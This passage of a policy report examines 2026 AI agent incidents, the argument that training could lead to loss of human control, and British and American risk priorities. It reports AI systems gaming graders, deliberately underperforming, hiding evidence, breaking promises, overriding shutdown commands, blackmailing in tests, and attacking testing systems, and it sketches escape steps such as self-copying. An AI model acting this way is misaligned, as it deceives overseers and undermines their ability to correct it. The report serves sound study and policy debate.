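The number of tasks is just as uncertain, and a task can be anything from a ten-second search to three days of programming. Suppose agents carry out ten million tasks a day and the public hears of 20 incidents in a year. That would be about one reported incident per 180 million tasks. If only one incident in 1,000 becomes public, the true rate would be about one per 180,000. We can't tell from the published record which figure is closer to the truth.

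Test results can't show how often AI systems take unrequested actions in everyday use, because the conditions differ in ways that could make the everyday rate higher or lower. Testers choose hard tasks and remove safeguards, which makes misconduct more likely. Everyday users set easier tasks but may give an agent access to their email, bank account and customer records with nobody watching. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, which is mildly reassuring, but few people outside the AI companies have the records needed to look for it.

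A better estimate would come from a random sample of ordinary agent sessions, rated by reviewers on an agreed scale of severity. If they checked 3,000 sessions and found no serious unrequested action, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 1,000. At ten million tasks a day, that could still mean nearly 10,000 such actions daily, so reviewers would need a far larger sample to rule out rare but serious harm. OpenAI has already used AI to search millions of training and test runs for misconduct. A similar search of customers' sessions would need privacy safeguards, and people would have to check enough of the results to estimate how many cases the AI missed.

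## Do unrequested actions show that humans could lose control of AI?

Unrequested actions do not by themselves show that humans could lose control of AI. The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents sometimes get around limits, and hide what they have done, to finish a task. But people could still stop those agents once they noticed them, and loss of control means that people no longer can. The incidents are a warning of loss of control only if more capable systems would behave the same way and people failed to get better at catching them. Experiments give moderate support to the idea that training produces the behaviour, so it could well persist, but it is much less certain whether people will get better at catching it.

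### From cheating to loss of control

The case for a connection, which we can call the continuity argument, has five steps:

1. Training makes whatever earns a high score more common.
2. Some high scores are easier to reach by ignoring limits.
3. More capable systems find more ways to do this.
4. Some of those ways involve avoiding correction, for example by hiding evidence from the people in charge.
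5. A capable enough system could avoid correction so well that people never regained control.

Step 1 is close to how reinforcement learning works. Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts ignore a limit and succeed 60% of the time, while the other 90% respect it and succeed 40% of the time. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its success rate, the share of attempts that ignore the limit rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%, after one round and to about 86% after ten, even though training rewards only success.

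*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation simpler than real training. Traits that tended to accompany good answers spread even though the reward formula ignored them, and traits that accompanied bad answers declined. The study tracks these changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. In the example above, that is 0.018 / 0.42, or a rise of 4.3 percentage points in the first round.

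Step 2 also has good evidence, since OpenAI's own training records show agents earning rewards by cheating.

The evidence for step 3 is mixed. More capable models find more forbidden routes, and the latest can break into practice networks that models released a few months earlier could not. But whether models take those routes seems to depend heavily on how developers trained them. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both among the most capable models of that summer, yet Mythos 5 had a much worse record in AISI's test, although the numbers were small.

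An agent could avoid correction, in step 4, without anything like a wish to rebel. Suppose the café owner keeps reinstating the insurance her agent cancels. If the agent's score depends on lowering her monthly bills, it would do better by sending the insurer's emails to her spam folder. Real agents have done comparable things. Those that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to fool a grader, and one of AISI's agents edited its public posts after someone challenged it. These cases are evidence that step 4 can happen, though the evidence comes mostly from hard tests with weakened safeguards.

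Step 5 is an inference. To escape control for good, a system would have to keep running after people tried to shut it down. It would probably have to copy itself to computers those people did not control, obtain money or computing power, and stay hidden for a long time. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, at the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves or deliberately underperforming without being prompted. The agents of 2026 went further than that record suggested they would, but their deception lasted days and depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

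### The blackmail tests and their critics

In June 2025 Anthropic published the best-known test of whether models would act against the organisations they work for. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic gave 16 leading models access to company email in simulated businesses and let them act without approval. In one scenario, an employee threatened the model's goal or its continued use, and the model could discover that the employee was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee in as many as 96% of runs (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints or took actions that could have led to someone's death.

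The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) took the results as a serious sign that worries about rogue AI were no longer science fiction. He wrote that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, espionage or even murder to avoid being replaced. Anthropic made a narrower claim in its own summary, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. It wrote that models from every developer did such things in at least some cases, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

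A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who worked at AISI, compared research on AI deception with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language in *Lessons from a Chimp*. The ape researchers reported astonishing feats until one of them, Herbert Terrace, reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues argued that several habits in AI deception research made its evidence weaker than it looked, though they did not deny that AI might become dangerous.

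One habit is relying on anecdotes. In a much-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was blind. But a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing, and because the full exchange is not public, outsiders can't tell what else the researcher suggested.

Some studies also use scenarios that lead the model towards bad behaviour. The blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Many studies also lack a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation, such as conflicting instructions. A model looks sinister when it wavers between finishing a task "at all costs" and allowing someone to shut it down, as it has been told to do both. Summerfield and colleagues point out that it might waver in the same way between two desserts if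 it were told to recommend one and also told that the other was better.

They also object to attributing human beliefs and desires to models. They compare a model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster is little evidence of how he behaves offstage.

Researchers who run such tests accept much of this, especially the need for controls when estimating how often a behaviour occurs. They reply that the blackmail study was designed instead to find any situation in which safety training fails, since one clear failure disproves the claim that a model always behaves well. They had also said openly that the scenarios were artificial. They argue that the role matters, rather than the actor behind it, because users deal with the role. An agent playing a ruthless employee can do real damage if it has real passwords.

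Both sides are right about different claims. The tests showed that safety training in 2025 had gaps, but the 96% figure is not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real workplace. The human-like language matters less than the critics suggest, provided that researchers define their terms by what the model does, because an action can be harmful even if we can't tell whether the model meant it.

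Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extended the critique and proposed three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something in a particular setting, functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has harmful effects in realistic use, and causal evidence shows why it happens. They argue that many studies present behavioural evidence as if it were causal. In their own experiments, the share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI judge and cut-off they used to score the same set of answers.

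They also discuss tests in which models overrode a command to shut themselves down. A follow-up investigation found that much of this behavior, which some people took for self-preservation, came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. That is good evidence against a survival instinct, but it barely weakens the continuity argument, which doesn't depend on one. An agent that disables its off switch so that it can finish its task is an example of step 4.

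Some defenders of early warnings say that waiting for strong evidence could be disastrous, and that calls for more evidence delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify monitoring, outside testing and incident reporting. They want researchers to act on uncertain findings where necessary without describing them as settled. That seems right, because high stakes can justify acting on a finding without making it more likely to be true.

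### Do models learn to please the grader?

The continuity argument depends on what a model learns in training. The model might learn to do what its developer wants, or whatever its grader rewards. Both produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in a training run that included no safety training. The main steps were:

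- They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leaders or users wanted the opposite.
- They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
- They gave both copies the same tasks and measured whose preference each followed.

A model whose only goal is to do what the leaders want should follow their preference in both copies, whereas a model trying to please the grader should follow the grader's. Putting the preferences in training documents rather than in the instructions also made the model less likely to recognise a test and give the answer it expected the testers to want.

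In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish the job only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
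| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% means that the late version was more honest than the early one when the documents said that honesty would be rewarded. Training had made the model's honesty depend on the grader, rather than simply making it dishonest. The researchers found a similar change in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports.

They also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Its tendency to favour users over leaders, or to favour either group over a fictional EU law, changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the version from late in training was just better at learning whatever the documents said.

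The effect was stronger in two open-weight models that another team had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it raised the shift only from 2 to 15 points.

This experiment gives much stronger evidence about causes than the blackmail tests. It compared opposed conditions and measured the effect, and its use of innocent style choices avoids the problem of a menacing story. But the evidence that the tendency grows comes from one training run of one model family, and from short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small or uncertain. The extra training could also have changed the models in ways nobody noticed, and the public never used these versions of o3.

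A model that pleases its grader is also not obviously out of control, since it would be quite obedient as long as people decide what the grader rewards and the grader sees everything important. Problems arise when nobody is grading, when the grader is easy to fool, or when the agent can tamper with the grading. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

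More training may not fix this. If a grader rewards good conduct, a model that behaves well only to earn the reward gets the same score as one that would behave well anyway, so the reward does not favour the second model. Højmark and colleagues consider this a risk for future models but have not shown that safety training fails this way.

### Were the incidents ordinary security failures?

Human failures could instead explain the 2026 incidents, without any theory about what models learn. OpenAI's security was weak, and its staff missed several warnings. Britain's AI minister concluded that known precautions would almost certainly have prevented such incidents.

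People have lost control of computer programs before. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a small program that spread much faster than he had intended and disrupted thousands of computers. Administrators removed it, and network security improved. On this view, AI agents are a more complicated version of a familiar problem, and developers should fix their servers before anyone discusses the risk of extinction.

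This interpretation is right about what would have stopped these agents, but precautions that contain one generation of models may not contain the next, as the Zero Energy test showed. Agents can increasingly study the defences in their way and devise new ways around them, which the Morris worm could not do.

People also use AI more as models improve, so monitoring has to improve even if each agent behaves as well as before. If agents make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get around limits and monitors miss 1%, ten go unnoticed. If use grows tenfold, monitors can miss no more than 0.1% if the number is to stay at ten.

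Policy researcher Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

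The two readings also overlap. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues borrow the safety-engineering view that a system is out of control once it leaves the limits that keep it safe, even if every part works as designed. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack was both a security failure and a small, temporary loss of control.

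They also distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising oversight. OpenAI had some of both, because agents hid their work and staff missed or dismissed the signs. Even if its agents were honest, a company could lose control passively by relying on decisions that nobody checked.

### Why hacking skill matters to both risks

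A model that can break into a network for a criminal can also do so in pursuit of its own task. Either way, it has to find flaws, steal login details and move between computers. An agent trying to escape oversight might use the same skills to leave its test environment, alter the logs or run copies of itself on someone else's machines. An agent that behaved just as badly but lacked these skills would mostly fail, and its attempts would warn its developer without causing harm.

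AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and went as far as running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but it required hacking skill.

Tests of hacking ability are therefore risky in themselves, because the conditions that reveal a model's full ability also encourage unrequested actions.

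Some protections reduce the risks of both misuse and loss of control. Fixing software flaws helps keep out criminals and runaway agents, and a model that lacks hacking knowledge is less able to help a criminal or break into systems on its own. But checking customers' identities doesn't stop an honest customer's agent from taking harmful actions nobody requested, and a refusal works only if the model or a filter recognises the danger. Developers also run their strongest models internally before releasing them, so limits on public access can't prevent a loss of control inside the company during that period.

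AI attackers still struggle to stay hidden, as Irregular found with GPT-6 Astra. This may be the most reassuring finding in the debate, because people can usually stop an agent they have noticed. The ability to evade detection is also important to track, since a large improvement would help spies and criminals as much as it would weaken human control.

### Which observations would separate the readings?

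If the incidents were mainly the result of bad set-ups, clear instructions should largely end the behaviour. The evidence is mixed. Attacks on outside systems fell sharply when OpenAI used its commercial instructions and software, which supports the security reading. But the Hugging Face agents broke an explicit rule about which flaw to use, and the late version of o3 broke a promise it had just made. A useful experiment would change only the instructions and include tasks that an agent can't finish honestly. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for AI deception, similarly varies one factor at a time and separates what agents do unprompted from what they can do with guidance. However, the models it tested, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are too old to tell us much about the agents of 2026.

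If hacking tests caused the behaviour, it should also be rare outside them. The Medicare case, which began with an ordinary research task, and the coding experiments with o3 count against this. The Decoder mentions a report of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by fabricating results or hiding what they had done. These cases are varied, but they don't show how common the behaviour is. If a large random sample of ordinary sessions contained almost no such cases, the continuity argument would be much weaker for current products. METR also wants investigators to establish whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

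The strongest evidence that humans could lose control of AI would be misbehaviour that resists correction, because a fault that people can reliably train away is a much smaller threat. Anthropic has had some success with correction. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 no longer resort to blackmail in the company's tests, and explaining the principles behind good conduct along with examples worked better than examples alone. Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved, with good reason. Mythos 5, a later Claude model, had the worst record in AISI's test, so removing one kind of misbehaviour evidently did not remove others.

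A perfect score on the blackmail test could mean that Claude's conduct has changed or that it has learned what graders reward in such scenarios. Researchers could check by using the method of Højmark and colleagues to teach a corrected model that the grader no longer rewards restraint. If the model still behaved well, that would be good evidence that the correction had worked. If the blackmail returned, that would mean the correction had depended on the model expecting a reward for restraint.

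## Why do governments put these three risks first?

American officials have openly said they put these risks first because tests can demonstrate them and governments can deal with them without slowing the AI industry. British officials add that useful measures are ready now. Analysts infer two more reasons from what governments do: security agencies already handle hacking and weapons, and nobody needs a long forecast to take those threats seriously. These five reasons explain much of current policy, but none shows that losing control of AI matters less. In November 2026 Britain's prime minister put human control first.

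### Britain: from safety to security, then to control

The British government was at first concerned with both near-term and existential risks. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Sunak had said a few days earlier that humanity could, in the most extreme and unlikely cases, lose control of AI completely. He set up the AI Safety Institute the same month as the summit.

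The emphasis changed in February 2025. At the next big summit, in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text did not deal properly with national security. Three days after the summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept studying loss of control, but ministers talked about it less.

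The agent incidents of summer 2026 brought the subject back. In his September statement to Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, treated the incidents largely as failures of known precautions. He went further on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), calling the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority" and saying that Britain must build machines that leave human beings in charge. The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider covering loss of control in its cybersecurity legislation, and quoted Narayan's advice to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

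AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they told him there were "no known methods" of making sure a model always behaves as its developers intend. They also wrote that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Their main conclusion was that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this.

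Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and answered it before a committee of MPs the next day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

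- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Misuse appears only in the last of these, which reverses the emphasis of 2025. The compact is still a proposal. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. AISI is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

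### The United States: "demonstrable risks" and voluntary promises

President Biden's administration created the American counterpart to Britain's institute, and leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "Safety" from its name too and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said the centre's evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

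A year later, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The final text is narrower than Lutnick's list (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It provides for classified tests of how well models can hack. Developers of the most capable models can then choose to give the government access up to 30 days before they release the models to other trusted partners. The order does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control.

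Trump took up a wider set of risks on 29 September 2026, when he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page document says companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. It also says they should make sure their models don't hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways", and that an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board should each check that these controls work.

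The accord therefore names almost exactly the three risks that this account began with. Mascellino links the wording on unintended hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other people's systems without permission. Neither Mascellino nor *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions any clause on extinction or a permanent loss of control. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, and on the same day as the accord he ordered federal agencies to do so too. So the accord's title need not refer to AI far more capable than people, which is what researchers usually mean by "superintelligence".

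The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He has created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry it out. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

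Meanwhile the government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but outsiders cannot check whether politics has affected the centre's results while it publishes nothing.

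### Which reasons do officials actually give?

Officials rarely explain why they rank one danger above another. Some of the reasons below come from their statements, and others are inferences from their actions.

| Reason for putting the three risks first | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can demonstrate them | Stated in June 2025 | Inferred from what AISI tests |
| Existing security agencies can own them | Inferred from who got the work | Inferred from the use of a cybersecurity bill |
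| Measures are available now | Inferred from the order's short deadlines | Stated in October 2026 |
| They need no long forecast | Inferred | Inferred |
| They fit a policy of rapid AI growth | Growth policy stated, effect on priorities inferred | Link between security and growth stated in 2025 |

### Risks that tests can demonstrate

Lutnick's word "demonstrable" fits cyberattacks well, since models have broken into practice networks and investigators have traced real attacks to people using AI. It fits biological weapons less well. The one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI, and officials infer the danger of an attack from tests showing that models contain dangerous knowledge and help people write better plans. The word hardly fits chemical weapons at all, because nobody has published a comparable trial.

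Similar reasoning would put loss of control on the list. Agents have ignored limits and hidden their actions, both in tests and on real computers. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment "is not solved". This evidence is no weaker than the evidence on chemical weapons, so an official who applied the same standard to both would have to add loss of control or drop chemical weapons.

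A more defensible reading of Lutnick is that he was telling a small testing centre which evaluations to run. The centre can test only what it can measure, so it makes sense to plan its work around measurable risks. But that gives the rest of the government no reason to ignore a danger that the centre can't yet measure.

### Agencies that already exist

Trump's order relied on existing agencies. He told the Treasury to form a clearing house for software flaws, and the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-making, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

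TechTarget infers in an article on AI governance that Trump chose to focus on cyberattacks because these agencies could deal with them, though Trump did not say so himself. It argues that security threats tend to fit existing regulation and are easier to identify and assign to somebody, so they often get attention before problems such as lost jobs or concentrated power. It adds that the order came after reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws unusually fast.

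TechTarget contrasts this with a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, led by MIT researchers. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. On current trends, they gave 18 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. Five stayed above 10% even with better precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

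Weapons and cyberattacks are on that shorter list, so the survey supports giving them priority. It also suggests that governments' lists leave out other serious risks, some of which no agency is clearly responsible for. It can't show how much weight extinction deserves, because it would count both a cyberattack costing $101 billion and the death of everyone as catastrophes.

Existing agencies are a practical choice because they have staff, budgets and legal powers, whereas a new body might take years to become useful. But an agency tends to look for the dangers it already understands. Under the order, for example, the NSA tests models for hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could do most of a company's AI research might never qualify as a covered frontier model, although it could bring recursive self-improvement closer.

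Governments can also make a new body responsible for a new problem. Narayan's example was the British factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. Britain did something similar for AI when it founded AISI, which now has more than a hundred technical experts. If no American agency is clearly responsible for preventing loss of control, that is partly because the government has not assigned the task to one.

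### Measures available now, and where the British money goes

A minister who pays for repairs to hospital software can soon count the repairs, but may wait years for any results from research on controlling future AI systems. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in public systems, and the Cabinet Office said that extending the work would reduce risk in the short term. Trump's order also concentrates on things officials can do quickly, with deadlines of 30 days for most of the defensive work and 60 days for the framework on testing and early access.

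But governments can already act on loss of control as well. Britain's October measures included planning for serious incidents involving agents, looking at how companies might report near misses, and supporting ways to verify developers' claims. None of these depends on a scientific breakthrough. As de Zoete and Burnikell warned, the lack of a solution is a reason to start research sooner, particularly if it will take a long time.

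British spending still leans towards defence against misuse. The latest Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money is for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for councils, hospitals and schools. Only the testing bears directly on loss of control, and much of AISI's testing concerns hacking and biology. The announcement from Burnham's office gave no breakdown, so it doesn't show how much Britain spends on keeping AI under human control.

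Spending is an imperfect guide to priorities, because protecting thousands of schools and hospitals is expensive, while negotiating an international agreement costs little and could matter more. Still, Burnham's rhetoric has changed more than the spending figures have. The legislative programme he described on the same day was also mostly about cybersecurity.

America's CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. This suggests that even the "demonstrable" risks Lutnick told the centre to study have not been a high priority, though American defence and intelligence agencies may do similar work with their own, less visible budgets.

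### Do near-term risks avoid the need for forecasts?

A government can act on last month's cyberattack without predicting what AI will be like in 2035. This probably makes the near-term risks attractive to officials, who have to justify spending to sceptical colleagues and voters. This reason doesn't appear in any of the official texts, though it is close to what Lutnick meant by "demonstrable". TechTarget points out that uncertain future risks make it hard to set clear regulatory thresholds. Forecasts about AI have also been wrong in both directions. For example, experts overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, and progress in hacking was faster than the published trends.

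Near-term policy also depends on forecasts of harms that have not happened. The NCSC has said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years. The case for preventing biological attacks depends even more on prediction, because no AI-assisted attack has killed large numbers of people. These forecasts cover shorter periods than some forecasts about extinction, so they are probably more reliable.

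The other problem is that loss of control may no longer be a distant risk. AISI's letter was about what could happen "on the current course", and Burnham said the world was approaching a tipping point. Part of the evidence came from the companies. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September 2026 at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding their shares in the company.

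That figure compares the value OpenAI put on the agents' computing with the cost of its staff. It leaves out shares, which can be a large part of pay at an AI company, so it understates the cost of staff. The comparison shows that OpenAI was using agents for research on a very large scale, but not that agents did twice as much useful research as people. Anyone who dismisses recursive self-improvement as a problem for a later decade now has to explain why the current trend will stop.

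### A policy of rapid growth

American officials are clearest about their support for fast AI development. In the June order, Trump credited the country's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts his approach with Biden's "top-down" regulation and promises to deploy the best and safest technology rapidly against any threat. In Britain in 2025, Kyle similarly presented AISI's new focus on security as a way to help the economy grow.

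Defending against cyberattacks fits this policy especially well because it mostly means strengthening the systems that attackers target, and AI companies can sell products for that. There is also a serious security argument for developing AI quickly. If the United States slowed down and China did not, American defenders might face attackers with better models than their own.

Critics think this reasoning prevents discussion of some dangers. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration can oppose slowing development as strategically dangerous because it treats American technological primacy as a national-security imperative. A pause would then count as a security threat, even if it was meant to prevent a worse one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the September accord as "Press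 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The conflict is sharpest over what happens inside AI companies. Governments can address much of the misuse risk when a company releases a model, after most of its development is finished. But the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development. Reducing them could mean limiting how companies train models or use agents in their own research, which would directly affect the speed of progress. Even so, AISI says in the paper that it wants to help the industry agree on good practice, not mandate requirements for developers.

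However, a wish for growth only partly explains which risks governments choose. It better explains why they treat all of them gently. Trump's early-access scheme is voluntary even for hacking ability, the danger he takes most seriously. China, which also wants rapid growth, published an official AI safety framework in 2024 that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the possibility that AI might try to seize control from humans. The framework is guidance, so naming that last danger put little burden on China's companies. A government can therefore list loss of control as a risk while promoting the industry.

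### Acting early or waiting for proof

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI abilities change quickly, while good evidence about their risks takes time to gather. If governments act early, they may impose measures that prove useless or needlessly costly and are hard to remove. If they wait for better evidence, the harm may arrive first or grow too large to prevent.

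How much evidence a government should wait for depends on how fast its chance to act is disappearing. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion, and a danger that may or may not be real would do £100 billion of damage. Taken now, the precaution would prevent 80% of the damage. Alternatively, the government could wait a year, find out for certain whether the danger is real, and pay only if it is. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real and *q* is the share of the damage that the precaution would still prevent after the delay, the expected costs in billions of pounds are:

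- acting now: 1 + 20*p*
- waiting: *p* × (1 + 100 × (1 − *q*))

| Share of damage still preventable after a year | Acting now is cheaper if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 80% (delay does no harm) | Never |
| 70% | 9% |
| 40% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 1.4% |

In the first row, waiting is better however large the danger, because delay costs nothing and might save £1 billion. In the last row, even a small chance of danger justifies acting. Governments face a harder choice in practice, because waiting a year rarely brings certainty and acting early may do unexpected damage.

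Many cyber risks are near the top of this table. An attack on one hospital does harm, but it shows other hospitals what to fix, so governments can learn as they go. Publishing the parameters of a dangerous model is nearer the bottom, because nobody can recall the copies. Recursive self-improvement could be there too if it sped up research so much that waiting a year would use up most of the time for precautions. People disagree about whether it would.

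Governments also have options between acting fully and doing nothing, such as having developers report near misses and let outsiders test their models. These measures cost relatively little, are easy to reverse, and produce the evidence that governments lack. They need less proof to justify than a ban or a pause. Burnham's second and third guardrails are largely of this kind, so one can support them without being confident that AISI's warning is right.

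### Can a government demand proof of a harm that could happen only once?

Whether a harm can be demonstrated is a reasonable test if the harm can recur. If officials underestimate ransomware, they will see their mistake when attacks occur and can change the policy. They could not correct the same mistake about extinction or a permanent loss of control, so if they waited for the harm to occur before acting, they would be too late.

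The historical record gives little help in estimating existential risk. Suppose frontier AI has existed for three years without a permanent loss of control. By the usual 95% standard, that is compatible with a risk of up to 63% a year, since a 37% chance of getting through each year gives about a 5% chance of getting through all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). That figure is an upper bound and gives no reason to think the risk is anywhere near that high. Three years is too short a record to rule out much, and the systems of those years were much weaker than the ones people worry about. The record is even less useful for extinction, because anyone able to examine it must be living in a world where extinction has not happened.

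Other industries manage dangers that they do not want to demonstrate. TechTarget notes that aviation and nuclear energy rely on strict oversight and safety testing even for very unlikely accidents. Engineers understand aircraft and reactors well enough to test parts, study near misses and work out how failures could combine. People understand much less about how an AI model produces its behaviour, so a similar analysis would leave larger gaps.

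It would also be a mistake to stop demanding evidence altogether. Anyone can describe a catastrophe that would happen only once, and a government that acted on every such story could justify almost any restriction, including ones that mainly protect established companies from competitors. Lutnick's emphasis on what can be demonstrated provides some protection against that.

Officials could instead ask for evidence about the steps that would lead to a loss of control: whether systems try to avoid correction, whether they can do so unnoticed, and whether they could survive a determined effort to stop them. The incidents of 2026 are evidence of the first two, but not of the third. Evidence on each question could weaken the case for concern as well as strengthen it, and a government could decide in advance how it would respond. Researchers can test parts of the third step on isolated computers,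 but they can't safely test whether a system could escape human control for good, so a government will have to decide whether to act on that step without the demonstration that Lutnick asked for.

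## What do laws and company safety rules require for each risk?

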